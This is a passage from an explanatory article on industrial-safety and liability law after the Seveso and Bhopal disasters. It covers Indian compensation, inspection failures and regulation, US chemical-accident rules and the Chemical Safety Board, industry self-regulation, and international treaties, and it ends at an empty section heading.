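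Governments' strongest power is to close a plant. They must prohibit the use of a site, or part of it, if the operator's safety measures are seriously deficient, and may do so if the operator has failed to submit a required document on time. Operators can appeal. For lesser breaches, each country sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

### Could compliance have made Seveso's aftermath worse?

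Seveso III does not specify who must compensate accident victims. It only allows the Commission to examine the operator's financial responsibility, including insurance, in connection with other European laws. In their United Nations University account of Seveso, De Marchi, Funtowicz and Ravetz believe that safety rules could nevertheless affect compensation.

They imagine that if the first directive had been in force in 1976, ICMESA would have submitted its safety report, the authorities would have raised no objection, and the reactor would still have released its contents. They accept that officials would have identified the dioxin sooner and evacuated people faster, but they doubt that residents would have been much less afraid or that the town would have escaped its stigma.

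They worry that the company would then have used its compliance to contest the claims. In their view, firms accept the cost of regulation partly because it gives them legal protection, and even a modest dispute could have delayed the payments that helped the town recover. They call this a moral paradox because a rule that makes accidents less likely might also make it harder to repair the damage from those that still happen.

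The argument is strongest where victims have to prove that a company was careless, because a safety report that the authorities had examined without objection would be useful evidence for the defence. But the directive itself offers no such protection. The operator must still take all necessary measures after the authority has read the report, and a victim could argue that a catastrophic release shows that the operator had not taken them. Whether that argument would succeed depends on national liability law.

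The imagined case also depends on ICMESA obtaining a clean report without changing the plant. An honest report would have described a bursting disc too small for a runaway reaction and a vent that opened over a residential area. The company would have had to change the plant if the authorities had objected, and it could hardly have claimed to comply if it had hidden these facts.

Bhopal also weakens the argument. India had no equivalent of the Seveso directive in 1984, so Union Carbide had no approved safety report to cite in its defence, yet it still contested its responsibility and blamed a saboteur. A lack of prior regulation therefore does not make a company accept blame. Roche's quick offer probably had more to do with the obvious source of the dioxin and with compensation claims that a large drug company could afford to pay.

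The argument gives governments a reason to state in their liability laws that complying with safety rules does not excuse a company from compensating victims. But it is a weak reason to do without safety rules, because the faster evacuation that the three authors themselves expect would have spared people days of exposure to dioxin, and later compensation could not undo that exposure.

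## What rules did India adopt after Bhopal, and how have they been applied?

India's first law after Bhopal dealt with compensation rather than safety. Lawyers had filed about 145 claims for victims in American courts, but most of the injured were too poor to pay for a case against a multinational. On 29 March 1985 Parliament passed the Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster (Processing of Claims) Act, which gave the central government the exclusive right to sue on the victims' behalf.

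A national government could face Union Carbide on more equal terms than a shantytown family could. But the victims lost control of their claims, and the government had its own interests, since public authorities had licensed the plant. Amnesty International cites a secret document of 28 February 1985 describing an agreement between the government and the company to push forward the company's compensation proposals.

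The Indian government sued Union Carbide in New York in April 1985. In May 1986 Judge John Keenan dismissed the case because India was the proper place to hear it, on condition that the company accept the authority of the Indian courts. The government filed a claim in Bhopal for $3.3 billion that September.

### The Delhi oleum leak and absolute liability

While the New York case was still open, a second leak led India's Supreme Court to rethink what a company owes its neighbours. M.C. Mehta, an environmental lawyer, had asked the court to close the Shriram chemical works in Delhi. On 4 and 6 December 1985, a year after Bhopal, oleum (fuming, concentrated sulphuric acid) escaped from one of the works' units. Down To Earth's *New laws Were written* reports one death. Two lawyers' organisations then asked the court to award compensation.

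The usual starting point was *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s. Under its rule of strict liability, a person who collects something dangerous on their land must pay for the damage if it escapes, even if they were not careless. The owner may avoid liability if the cause was an act of God, a stranger or the victim, if the victim had consented to the danger, if a statute authorised the activity, or if the use of the land was natural. A company that blamed a saboteur, as Union Carbide did, might invoke the exception for strangers, but would have trouble if the saboteur was its own employee.

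Chief Justice Bhagwati, in *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1986), rejected all these exceptions for hazardous industry. The judgment laid down absolute liability, under which an enterprise running a hazardous activity must compensate everyone it harms, whatever care it took. Bhagwati gave several reasons:

- The English rule came from the nineteenth century, and Indian courts were free to develop their own law for a modern industrial economy.
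- People outside a plant cannot work out which part of the process failed, so they should not have to prove it.
- A company that runs a dangerous process for profit should treat the cost of accidents as one of its overheads.
- Only the company has the resources to find the hazards, guard against them and warn people.

Bhagwati added that larger and more prosperous companies should pay more, so that the award deters them. This part of the ruling is harder to defend, because two people with the same injury could receive different sums if one lived near a richer company. A small firm can also hold enough poison to kill thousands, and if it cannot pay, the victims receive little under any liability rule.

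The judgment awarded the oleum victims no money. The judges ruled only four days after the hearing ended, and they left open whether a private company could be liable for violating the constitutional right to life. They told Delhi's legal aid board to bring the victims' claims in the ordinary courts within two months, at the local government's expense. Some judges later treated the new rule as a remark that did not bind other courts. The Supreme Court settled the matter in 1996, when it applied the rule to chemical plants whose waste had poisoned wells in Rajasthan.

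### The 1989 settlement

No court decided whether Union Carbide was liable to the people of Bhopal. In December 1987 the Bhopal district judge ordered the company to make an interim payment of 3.5 billion rupees, which the state's High Court cut to 2.5 billion. Union Carbide appealed to the Supreme Court, and during the appeal it settled with the government for 470 million dollars, 14 per cent of the original claim. The government agreed to the deal without consulting the survivors, and the court approved it in February 1989.

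The judges said they had a duty to secure immediate relief. That was a serious argument, because more than four years had passed and a full trial, followed by appeals and an attempt to collect the money in America, could have taken many more. But Muralidhar (2004), in *Unsettling Truths, Untold Tales*, found that the relief was neither immediate nor adequate. Every claimant surveyed for the study had waited at least seven years for a decision, and judges then spent no more than ten minutes on each case.

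The settlement also rested on a large undercount:

| | Assumed in 1989 | Claims awarded by March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,000 | 15,180 |
| Injuries | About 100,000 | 553,015 |
| Average per claim, before interest | About 4,560 dollars | About 830 dollars |

The averages are the 470 million dollar settlement divided by the number of claims. The court had expected families to receive 100,000 to 300,000 rupees for a death, but according to Muralidhar none of the awards exceeded 100,000. Injury claims averaged about 25,000 rupees. Under absolute liability, the victims would not have had to prove negligence, but the count of the injured would still have been wrong.

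In December 2010 the government asked the Supreme Court to reopen the settlement and add up to 78 billion rupees, then about 1.7 billion dollars. Survivors' groups argued that Union Carbide had obtained the settlement by fraud, because it had not disclosed that it knew even small doses could cause permanent injury. The court refused in March 2023 and faulted the government for never buying the insurance it had ordered in 1991 for people who fell ill later. Union Carbide maintains that the settlement was fair.

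### Criminal charges and the abandoned site

The 1989 settlement also ended the criminal cases, but the Supreme Court revived them after protests. Investigators had charged the accused with culpable homicide. In 1996 the Supreme Court reduced the charge against the Indian defendants to causing death by negligence, which carried a maximum sentence of two years. In June 2010 a Bhopal court convicted Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary and seven Indian nationals, and sentenced the seven men to the maximum. They appealed, and by 2024 no one had served time or paid a fine, according to Amnesty International.

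The American defendants never stood trial. Police arrested Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, in Bhopal four days after the leak and released him the same day. He left India, did not return to face the charges and died in 2014. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide in 2001 and says it is not responsible for Bhopal because it never owned or ran the plant. Dow first appeared before the criminal court in October 2023, and then only to dispute the court's authority over it.

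Union Carbide sold its Indian subsidiary in 1994, and the site went back to the state government in 1998 without a full clean-up. In January 2025 contractors took 337 tonnes of stored waste to Pithampur, another town in Madhya Pradesh, and finished burning it that June. About 900 tonnes of ash remain in storage there. The ash weighs more than the waste did, probably because the operators added lime and other materials during burning.

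Free Press Journal's *Jabalpur High Court Seeks Reports On Union Carbide Toxic Residue* describes a dispute over that ash. An official report in 2025 detected no mercury in it, but campaigners say the mercury content is high. The state's pollution control board has since given the High Court a new report, and the case was still pending on 2 December 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026). Burning the stored waste did not clean up the polluted soil and groundwater around the factory. Free Press Journal also reported that in August 2026 the Supreme Court told the High Court to hold monthly hearings on whether officials were carrying out a 2012 judgment about the victims' medical treatment.

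### New powers and new duties

Parliament passed the first general safety measure, the Environment (Protection) Act, in 1986. Until then, separate laws had covered factories, water and air, and no single law let the central government control dangerous chemicals. The new act let it make rules for hazardous substances and close a plant or cut off its electricity and water. The act set few duties for chemical companies, so its effect depended largely on how soon the government made those rules.

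In 1987 Parliament added a chapter on hazardous processes to the Factories Act. Several of its provisions match failures at Bhopal:

| What happened at Bhopal | What the 1987 amendment required |
|---|---|
| Local zoning barred polluting industry within two kilometres of the railway station, but Union Carbide persuaded officials to allow the plant. | A state committee of specialists advises on the site of a new or expanding hazardous factory. |
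| In March 1983 Shahnawaz Khan, a local lawyer, sent the company a legal notice about the danger to residents. The works manager called the allegations baseless. | The company must tell workers, officials and neighbours about the hazards and the safety measures. |
| Workers protested after the leaks of 1981 and 1982, without effect. | Workers may warn management and the inspector of an imminent danger, and management must act or refer the matter to the inspector. |
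| Parent and subsidiary disputed who was responsible. | A company's "occupier", the person legally responsible for the factory, must be one of its directors. |

The siting rules apply when a company builds or expands a factory, but they do not stop families from settling beside an existing one, as most of the Bhopal plant's nearest neighbours had done. Workers may give a warning but cannot stop the process themselves.

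The last provision also has a gap, because it identifies a responsible director in India but does not reach a foreign parent company. Down To Earth points out that a supplier of hazardous equipment can escape responsibility if the user promises in writing to operate it safely. Union Carbide similarly argued in its defence that its subsidiary had run the plant.

Detailed rules on major accidents took longer. In March 1989, the environment minister told members of Parliament that the rules were still in draft, according to the Parliament of India's *Chemical Disasters* (1989). By then, eighteen states and territories had identified their hazardous chemical plants. The government issued the rules on 27 November 1989, almost five years after the leak.

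### How the 1989 rules compare with Seveso

*The Manufacture, Storage and Import of Hazardous Chemical Rules, 1989*, issued by the Ministry of Environment & Forests, closely follow the first Seveso directive. They impose the same basic duties on operators, list industrial processes and isolated storage separately, and require a safety report only from sites above a second, higher threshold.

Later amendments made the Indian rules stricter than their model in several ways:

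| | First Seveso directive (1982) | Indian rules, as amended to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a new activity | Operator informs the authority | Operator needs the authority's approval |
| Outside safety audit | Not required | Every year |
| Inspection | No fixed interval | At least once a calendar year |
| Emergency drills | No fixed interval | Every six months on site, every year off site |
| Informing neighbours | Governments must ensure it | The operator must do it |
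| Controls on new housing nearby | None | None |

The timetable is stricter than that of today's Seveso law, which requires emergency tests only every three years. India also counts many more events as major accidents. One death, ten injuries on the site or one injury outside it is enough, so comparing the number of "major accidents" in India and Europe would be misleading.

The Indian rules share two weaknesses with the directive. They gave existing plants a long time to comply, and an amendment of October 1994 extended the deadline for preparing a safety report by another year, to almost eleven years after Bhopal. The rules also do not cap the quantity of a chemical that a plant may hold, although Down To Earth describes their thresholds as storage limits.

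On the night of the Bhopal leak, the police, doctors and plant managers had no shared plan. India's 1989 rules required emergency plans for the area around each plant, but the central, state and district crisis groups that would carry them out had no legal basis until new rules in 1996. The 1996 rules also added a local group for each industrial area, which must meet every month.

### Insurance for victims

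The Public Liability Insurance Act of 1991 was meant to get some money to victims quickly. Companies handling hazardous substances had to buy insurance that would pay without proof of fault, and victims could still sue for more. But insurers would not accept unlimited risk. A 1992 amendment required each company's cover to at least equal its paid-up capital, up to a ceiling of 500 million rupees. Each victim could claim at most 25,000 rupees under the Act, about the average award for an injury at Bhopal.

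A policy at the ceiling would pay 25,000 rupees each to 20,000 people, but Bhopal produced more than half a million successful claims. The act also based the required cover on a company's capital rather than on how many people its chemicals could harm, so a small company needed less insurance than a large one even if its tank was bigger.

Parliament passed another law in 1995 to create special courts for environmental accidents. No government brought it into force, and it was repealed in 2010, when the National Green Tribunal was set up instead. Bhattacharjee writes in *Rewriting an industrial hazards law that followed the Bhopal gas leak* that governments were also slow to make companies buy adequate insurance.

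Compensation is still uneven. In May 2020, a day after a styrene leak in Visakhapatnam, the National Green Tribunal ordered the company, LG Polymers, to deposit 500 million rupees towards the damage. In May 2022, a blast at a pesticide plant in Dahej killed eight people. The Supreme Court was still asking the Gujarat High Court to trace and compensate the victims in September 2026, as Roy reports in *Dahej industrial accident*.

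### What inquiries found after later accidents

The Visakhapatnam accident resembled Bhopal in several ways. Styrene, a liquid used to make plastics, reacts with itself and gives off heat if it gets too warm. The styrene had stood in a tank during a pandemic lockdown, and its vapour drifted over nearby homes and killed 12 people. A committee appointed by the state government blamed poor tank design, inadequate refrigeration and a breakdown of the emergency response. Staff did not use the plant's siren to warn the neighbours.

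The best-documented test of inspection is the explosion that killed 54 people at Sigachi's plant near Hyderabad, Telangana, on 30 June 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Factories Dept Callous, Incompetent, Fudged Facts to Help Sigachi* summarises the 278-page report by state-appointed experts. The plant had no emergency shut-off, no alarm sensors, no outside hazard study and no emergency plan of the kind the 1989 rules require. An inspector visited on 12 December 2024, less than seven months before the explosion, and marked all of these as present.

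The same inspector answered "not applicable" to a question about who had examined the dryers, although the plant had several kinds of dryer. Inspection records from 2019 to 2024 listed some safety measures as missing one year, present the next and missing again later. The experts did not settle whether the inspectors were dishonest or did not understand what they saw. In either case, the state learned almost nothing accurate from the inspections.

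The company had failures of its own. Deccan Chronicle's *Sigachi Blast* reports that the company had increased production without strengthening the building. Five of the deaths came from a second explosion, in drums of sodium chlorite that the company had stored in breach of safety rules.

In April 2024 a reactor explosion killed six people at SB Organics, a drug-ingredient plant in the same Telangana district as the Sigachi plant. A state committee recommended reforms that July. A year later the government had not carried them out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana*, and by then the Sigachi plant had exploded.

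In March 2026 an explosion at SBL Energy, a detonator factory near Nagpur in western India, killed 26 workers. Explosives plants have their own regulator and rules, and the regulator's officials found improperly stored explosives, untrained staff and unauthorised equipment (Fartode, *Explosive storage lapses, illegalboiler in focus after blast in SBL*, 2026). Police later told the Bombay High Court that unskilled workers had handled hazardous chemicals. The chairman and chief executive were still missing a month after the blast (Nagpur Today, *SBL blast exposes deadly negligence*, 2026). In October the central government asked the court to close the case because its inquiry was complete. The judges kept the case open until January 2027 after the petitioner's lawyer raised the legal provisions on publishing inquiry reports (The Hitavada, *HC seeks complete inquiry into SBL factory blast*,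 2026).

That same month, explosions at two chemical plants in Gujarat killed nine workers within days. Four died at a dye factory (Hindustan Times, *Four workers killed in explosion at chemical manufacturing unit in Gujarat’s Gandhinagar*, 2026). Five died when a reactor burst, apparently while hydrogen was being added to a chemical (Hindustan Times, *Five workers killed, as many injured in blast at chemical unit*, 2026).

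### Are the laws weak, or only their enforcement?

Many Indian environmental lawyers think the laws are mostly sound but that officials do not enforce them. Business Standard's *Bhopal changed very little in India* (2014) quotes one of them, Ritwick Dutta, who could not recall a significant case in which the administration had acted first to prevent or punish pollution. Most successes came from lawsuits. In 1986 the central government set up five regional offices to monitor pollution, each with fewer than ten people, and they were almost the same size in 2014. By then the government was approving at least 1,000 industrial projects a year, or more than 20 for each regional staff member. State factory inspectors, a separate service, carry out most safety inspections.

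Other critics say governments weakened the laws themselves. Usha Ramanathan, a legal researcher, argued in 2004 that this had happened to the Factories Act and the insurance act. The Environment (Protection) Act originally allowed up to five years in prison for breaking its rules. In 2023, Parliament replaced this with a financial penalty of at most 1.5 million rupees, as part of a wider effort to make it easier to do business.

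Governments of different parties have complained that the environmental laws prolong the "licence raj", India's old system of permits that gave officials great power over business. Business Standard concedes that they may be right, because officials easily misuse the laws for corrupt ends. A company can therefore bear the cost of a permit that does not protect its neighbours.

The Sigachi report supports the first view most strongly. The inspector's form already listed the missing safeguards, so a stricter rule would probably have added another false "yes". But the low insurance limits and the lack of liability for foreign parent companies are faults in the laws, which honest inspection could not have fixed. The complaint about burdens also has some merit. Yearly audits and inspections and twice-yearly drills are a heavy timetable for a service with too few competent inspectors to check the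 results, and fewer but more thorough visits might protect people better.

On 21 November 2025 the government replaced the Factories Act with the Occupational Safety, Health and Working Conditions Code, which Parliament had passed in 2020. The code keeps the provisions on site appraisal, disclosure and workers' warnings. A workplace with powered machinery now counts as a factory if it has at least 20 workers, up from 10. Workplaces with few workers can still have major-accident hazards, since a few people can run a large tank, but the government can extend the code to smaller workplaces that do hazardous work.

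The government made the 1989 chemical rules under the Environment (Protection) Act, so they do not depend on the Factories Act. Since 2020 it has circulated drafts of new rules that would replace both the 1989 rules and the 1996 emergency rules. The experts who investigated the Sigachi explosion still judged the plant by the 1989 rules.

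## What changed in the United States and internationally after Bhopal?

Union Carbide also made MIC at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, whose tanks were the model for Bhopal's. After the disaster, the company stopped the MIC unit at Institute and assured Americans that nothing similar could happen there. In January 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disclosed that the plant had leaked MIC 28 times in five years. The same month Henry Waxman, a member of Congress, published a company warning from September 1984 about a runaway reaction in the Institute tanks. Union Carbide spent about 5 million dollars on safety improvements and restarted the unit in May.

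On 11 August 1985, steam in a tank's heating jacket warmed a mixture containing aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient, until it reacted and burst out. The cloud sent about 135 people to hospital, though none died. The company took about twenty minutes to alert the local authorities. Its new safety equipment included a computer that predicted where a gas cloud would drift, but the company had concentrated on the chemical that caused the Bhopal disaster and had not programmed the computer for aldicarb oxime.

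A series of later owners kept MIC at Institute. In August 2008, when Bayer owned the plant, a runaway reaction burst a vessel in a pesticide unit and killed two workers, an accident mentioned in the Maui News article *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. A tank holding about six tonnes of MIC stood some 25 metres away. Bayer's American chief executive later told Congress that the company had invoked a port-security law partly to avoid a public debate about MIC. Bayer then cut its MIC stock by about 80 per cent, and in March 2011 it gave up making the chemical. By then residents had sued, and the company had already decided to stop selling the pesticides. No American rule had limited how much MIC the plant could hold.

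### The right-to-know act of 1986

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, less than two years after Bhopal, as part of a larger law on cleaning up toxic waste. Under the act, each state appoints a commission, which sets up local committees of officials, firefighters, doctors, journalists, company staff and residents. A site with more than a set quantity of an extremely hazardous substance must notify the commission and local committee that it has the substance. It must also help the committee write an emergency plan and report an accidental release immediately.

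The act also requires companies to send the local committee and the fire service a yearly list of the hazardous chemicals on each site, with quantities and locations. Residents can ask to see the list. Manufacturers separately report how much of each of several hundred toxic chemicals they release in ordinary operation, and EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

These duties would have addressed some of the worst failures at Bhopal, where doctors did not know what the gas was and the police told people to run. But the act did not require companies to make their plants safer. Congress also gave the local committees no regular budget, so a poor county with a large chemical works might have a plan that no one had time to test.

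### Why did the prevention rules take longer?

Requiring companies to publish information costs them far less than requiring them to change their plants, and in 1986 Congress already had a bill on its agenda that was suitable for disclosure rules. The proposals on accident prevention ended up in a Clean Air Act revision that Congress had been trying to pass for most of the decade. Members from coal and car-making districts were fighting the revision over acid rain and exhaust fumes. The accident provisions had to wait until that dispute ended, although it had little to do with chemical accidents.

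On 23 October 1989, workers at the Phillips polyethylene plant in Pasadena, Texas, near Houston, were clearing a blocked pipe on a reactor. Someone had connected the air hoses to a valve the wrong way round, so it opened when it should have closed. No one had fitted the extra barrier that company procedures required for this job. About 39 tonnes of flammable gas escaped, reached a flame within two minutes and exploded, killing 23 workers.

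Bhopal had killed people outside the plant in another country, and American companies could say that their plants were better run. Pasadena made that defence much weaker. It also drew attention to flammable gases and maintenance contractors, and brought the issue to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. OSHA proposed a process safety standard in July 1990. The Clean Air Act Amendments became law that November and required OSHA to complete the standard, so Pasadena probably affected its timing and content more than whether there would be one.

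The 1990 amendments gave EPA until 15 November 1993 to write rules protecting the public. EPA published the list of substances in January 1994 and the main rule in June 1996, according to its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). Congress had told EPA to consult the secretaries of labour and transport and to coordinate its requirements with OSHA's, which was sensible but took time. EPA also had to decide how many substances to list, at what quantities, and how to treat small businesses that did not consider themselves part of the chemical industry. Companies had three years to comply with the main rule, so the first plans were due in mid-1999, fourteen and a half years after Bhopal.

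### How the two rules work

OSHA's Process Safety Management standard, issued in February 1992, protects workers. A company must collect the technical facts about its process, analyse what could go wrong, and repeat the analysis at least every five years. It must write operating procedures, train staff and contractors, maintain its equipment, investigate near misses and audit itself every three years. It must also review any change to the process before making it, a duty that would have applied to disconnecting the refrigeration at Bhopal.

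EPA's Risk Management Program covers people outside the fence. EPA sorts processes into three groups by the danger they pose to the public:

- Program 1 has the fewest duties. It is for processes with no recent accident that did harm off the site and no homes, schools or hospitals within reach of the worst case.
- Program 3 has the most duties, which are essentially the same as OSHA's. It covers processes under OSHA's standard and those in certain industries, unless they qualify for Program 1.
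- Program 2 covers everything else, often simpler processes at smaller businesses.

The operator of every covered site must work out how far a worst-case release could travel. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the whole contents of the largest vessel escape in ten minutes, and for a liquid, that they spill at once. The operator may count on a passive barrier, such as a wall around the tank, but not on equipment that needs power or a person to work it. At Bhopal, that rule would have excluded the scrubber, the flare and the water curtain. The operator must then estimate how many people live within that distance. No one is known to have made such an estimate for Bhopal or Seveso.

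The company includes the result in a risk management plan that it submits to EPA. Congress had intended the plans to be public, but in 1999 it restricted access to the worst-case sections after security officials warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets. People can still read those sections in federal reading rooms. The restriction may hinder attackers, but it also makes it harder for residents to find out whether they live in the danger zone.

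Each law has its own threshold, as the figures for MIC show:

| Law | Threshold for MIC | Main duty above it |
|---|---|---|
| Right-to-know act, 1986 | 227 kg | Help with the local emergency plan |
| OSHA standard, 1992 | 113 kg | Manage process safety |
| EPA rule, 1996 | 4.5 tonnes | Submit a risk management plan |
| Seveso III | 150 kg | Submit a safety report |

An American plant with four tonnes of MIC would have to analyse its process but would not have to submit a risk management plan to the EPA. In Europe, the full duties begin at about a thirtieth of the EPA's threshold for that plan.

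### A plan that no one has to approve

In Europe, the operator of a new upper-tier site must receive the authority's conclusions on its safety report before starting operations. American companies do not have to convince a regulator first. Under OSHA's standard, a company keeps its hazard analysis on file, and an inspector may later ask to see it. Companies send EPA a risk management plan, but the plan only summarises their programme, and they can operate without EPA approving it. An American regulator might therefore not read a weak safety argument, such as one that relied on Bhopal's scrubber, until after an accident.

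The American system needs fewer specialists, and companies cannot point to an approved report when victims sue. An approval also means little if the official who gives it does not understand the process, as the inspections at Sigachi in India showed. But checking plants mainly through inspections requires enough inspectors to visit them, and OSHA and EPA reach only a small share of sites each year.

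Both American rules also depend on lists. OSHA covers about 140 named chemicals, along with flammable gases and liquids in large quantities, so it misses many runaway reactions between ordinary ingredients. A 2002 study by the Chemical Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that more than half of 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals involved substances outside the rules. The rules probably wouldn't have covered ICMESA's reactor either. Neither agency lists TCDD, and the batch contained far too little flammable xylene to reach OSHA's threshold. Seveso III would cover the reactor because a runaway reaction could form TCDD.

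Congress partly filled this gap with a general duty in the 1990 amendments. Anyone who handles an extremely hazardous substance, listed or not, must identify the hazards, run a safe plant and limit the harm from any release. EPA can enforce this duty, but the duty does not specify what a company must record or submit. In practice, officials are most likely to use it after something has gone wrong.

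### Did Responsible Care improve its members?

The chemical industry had also begun to regulate itself. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as process safety, pollution and talking to neighbours. Chemical firms had a shared interest in the programme because the public tended to blame all of them for an accident at one. But each firm also had an incentive to leave the expense to the others while benefiting from the industry's better reputation.

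In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress had created after Bhopal for a different purpose, to test which motive was stronger. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with that expected for a plant of the same size in the same line of business. They followed members and non-members up to 1996. Firms that joined tended to pollute more than comparable firms to begin with, and afterwards they improved no faster and, if anything, more slowly.

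Emissions from the association's members had fallen, but so had those of other firms, so members' progress has to be compared with that of non-members. King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. The association did not publish each member's performance or expel firms that fell behind, so a firm could join and do little.

The study describes an earlier and weaker version of the programme, before the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. More importantly for Bhopal, the study relies on routine emissions, which are poor evidence about major accidents.

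Later work gives this second reply some support. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent, which supports King and Lenox. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds. Both results could be right, because an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Still, two-thirds is a surprisingly large effect for a programme with so little enforcement. Safer firms may have been more willing to join, and statistical corrections for this depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

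### Agreements between countries

The United Nations Environment Programme turned the local planning idea into a voluntary method called APELL (Awareness and Preparedness for Emergencies at Local Level) and published the handbook in 1988. A town forms a group of company managers, officials and residents, which lists the local hazards, compares existing emergency plans, fills the gaps, trains people and holds drills. Bhopal had needed this kind of preparation, and a town can begin it without waiting for a national law. But APELL gives no one the power to make a company attend or reduce what it stores.

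The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted decisions in 1988 on informing the public and on sharing information about accidents whose effects could cross a border. It published guiding principles on chemical accidents in 1992 and a third edition in 2023. The principles are advisory and have been useful mainly to officials who are already writing rules and want to know what other countries do.

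Two treaties go further:

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Economic Commission for Europe's Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents | 1992 | 2000 | About 40 parties, including the European Union |
| International Labour Organization's Convention 174 on major industrial accidents | 1993 | 1997 | About 20 of the organisation's 187 members |

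The Basel fire, which poisoned the Rhine, did more than Bhopal to bring about the European convention. The convention requires a country to identify plants whose accidents could harm a neighbouring country, tell that country about them, and consult it on prevention and emergency plans. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Governments added a protocol on compensation in 2003, after the cyanide spill at Baia Mare, but too few have ratified it to bring it into force.

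Convention 174 is closer to what Bhopal needed because it applies whether or not a border is nearby. Its main requirements resemble those of the Seveso directives, including a safety report and a policy on keeping hazardous plants away from homes. It also lets workers interrupt an activity, within the scope of their job, if they have good reason to think a major accident is imminent. India ratified the convention in 2008, but its factory law gives workers only a right to warn. The United States, Britain, Germany and China have not ratified it.

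The convention also covers exported hazards, but only narrowly. A country that prohibits a substance or process because it could cause a major accident must tell importing countries about the ban. This rule would not have helped Bhopal, because MIC was legal in West Virginia. An accompanying recommendation addresses Bhopal directly by saying that multinational companies should give workers equal protection at all their sites, but it is not binding.

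### The American rules in late 2026

EPA's programme has changed direction with each recent administration. After a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded in 2013 and killed 15 people, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety. EPA strengthened its rule in January 2017. But the government paused key provisions, and most never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). The first Trump administration withdrew most of the new prevention duties in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and extended many of them in March 2024.

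The 2024 rule is still law. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* notes that most of its deadlines were more than two years away when it took effect, and that companies have until May 2028 to update their risk management plans. On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to undo much of the rule. Comments were due by 11 May, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Extends Comment Period for Proposed Risk Management Program Updates* (2026). EPA received about 31,000 comments, and lawyers expected a final rule late in the year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). No final rule had appeared by early December.

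The table compares the two on the most important points, using Spencer Fane's summary of the proposal.

| Subject | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safer technology | Many refineries and chemical plants must study alternatives, and some must adopt safer measures | Only certain newly built processes need a study |
| Outside audits | Required after an accident | None, or only after two accidents in five years |
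| Workers | May stop unsafe work and must have a way to report hazards | These provisions go |
| Rejected safety advice | Company must record its reasons | No record required |
| Information for residents | Company provides it on request | EPA publishes some of it online |

The first row matters most. A study of safer alternatives examines whether a plant could use a less dangerous process or keep less of a substance, as the Bhopal plant could have done. EPA estimates that the proposal would save companies $235 million to $240 million a year. Most of that, about $169 million, is the cost of putting safer technology into practice.

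EPA argues that the 2024 rule duplicates OSHA's standard and burdens plants where no specific data show that it would prevent accidents. The first point has some force, since Congress told the two agencies to avoid duplication. But the data EPA wants could hardly exist, because most of the 2017 provisions never took effect and most of the 2024 deadlines have not arrived. Campaigners instead cite the total harm, which Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* puts at more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths at covered sites since 2004. Those figures show that there is harm left to prevent, but not that the 2024 rule's requirements would prevent it.

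### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board called the proposal "a significant step backwards", and its own future is in doubt. Congress created the Board in the 1990 amendments and modelled it on the agency that investigates air crashes. It did not begin work until 1998, because successive governments were slow to fund it. The Board investigates accidents and has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, but it cannot write rules or impose fines.

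The White House argues that EPA and OSHA already do the Board's work. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, told Maui News that those agencies mainly look for violations of existing rules, while the Board can examine causes that no rule covers. The 2002 study of reactive chemicals supports his point, because compliance inspectors would have had little reason to count accidents outside the rules. Closing the Board would also save very little, since it has fewer than 50 staff and spends about $14 million a year.

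Two accidents in 2026 gave defenders of the Chemical Safety Board more examples to cite. In April, a leak at the Ames Goldsmith plant in West Virginia killed two workers. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that a tank with a capacity of 900,000 gallons (about 3.4 million litres) collapsed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, on 26 May, killing 11 people. The Board would investigate accidents of this kind, but nothing suggests that the threat to its budget caused either one.

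Congress has so far refused to close the Chemical Safety Board. In January 2026, both chambers approved $14 million to fund it until 30 September, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). The House bill for the following year would provide $8 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*. Over the summer, each chamber also passed a stopgap in case the full budget was late. The House version runs to 4 December and the Senate version to 11 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026).

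Vacancies may be a more urgent problem for the Board than money. In January it had only two of its five members, too few for a quorum, and Safety+Health reports that both terms end in February 2027. Unless the president nominates replacements and the Senate confirms them, the Board could then have a budget and investigators but no members.

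## Have the rules reduced major accidents?

No one has measured how much the rules have reduced the risk of major accidents, and Europe's own statistics are too weak to show a reduction. In a statement for the fiftieth anniversary of the Seveso accident, quoted by Magenta (2026) in *Seveso, 50 years on*, the European Commission credited the first directive with "a significant reduction in the risk of major accidents". That is plausible, since a law that makes firms look for ways their plants could explode ought to prevent some explosions.

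### Europe's accident count

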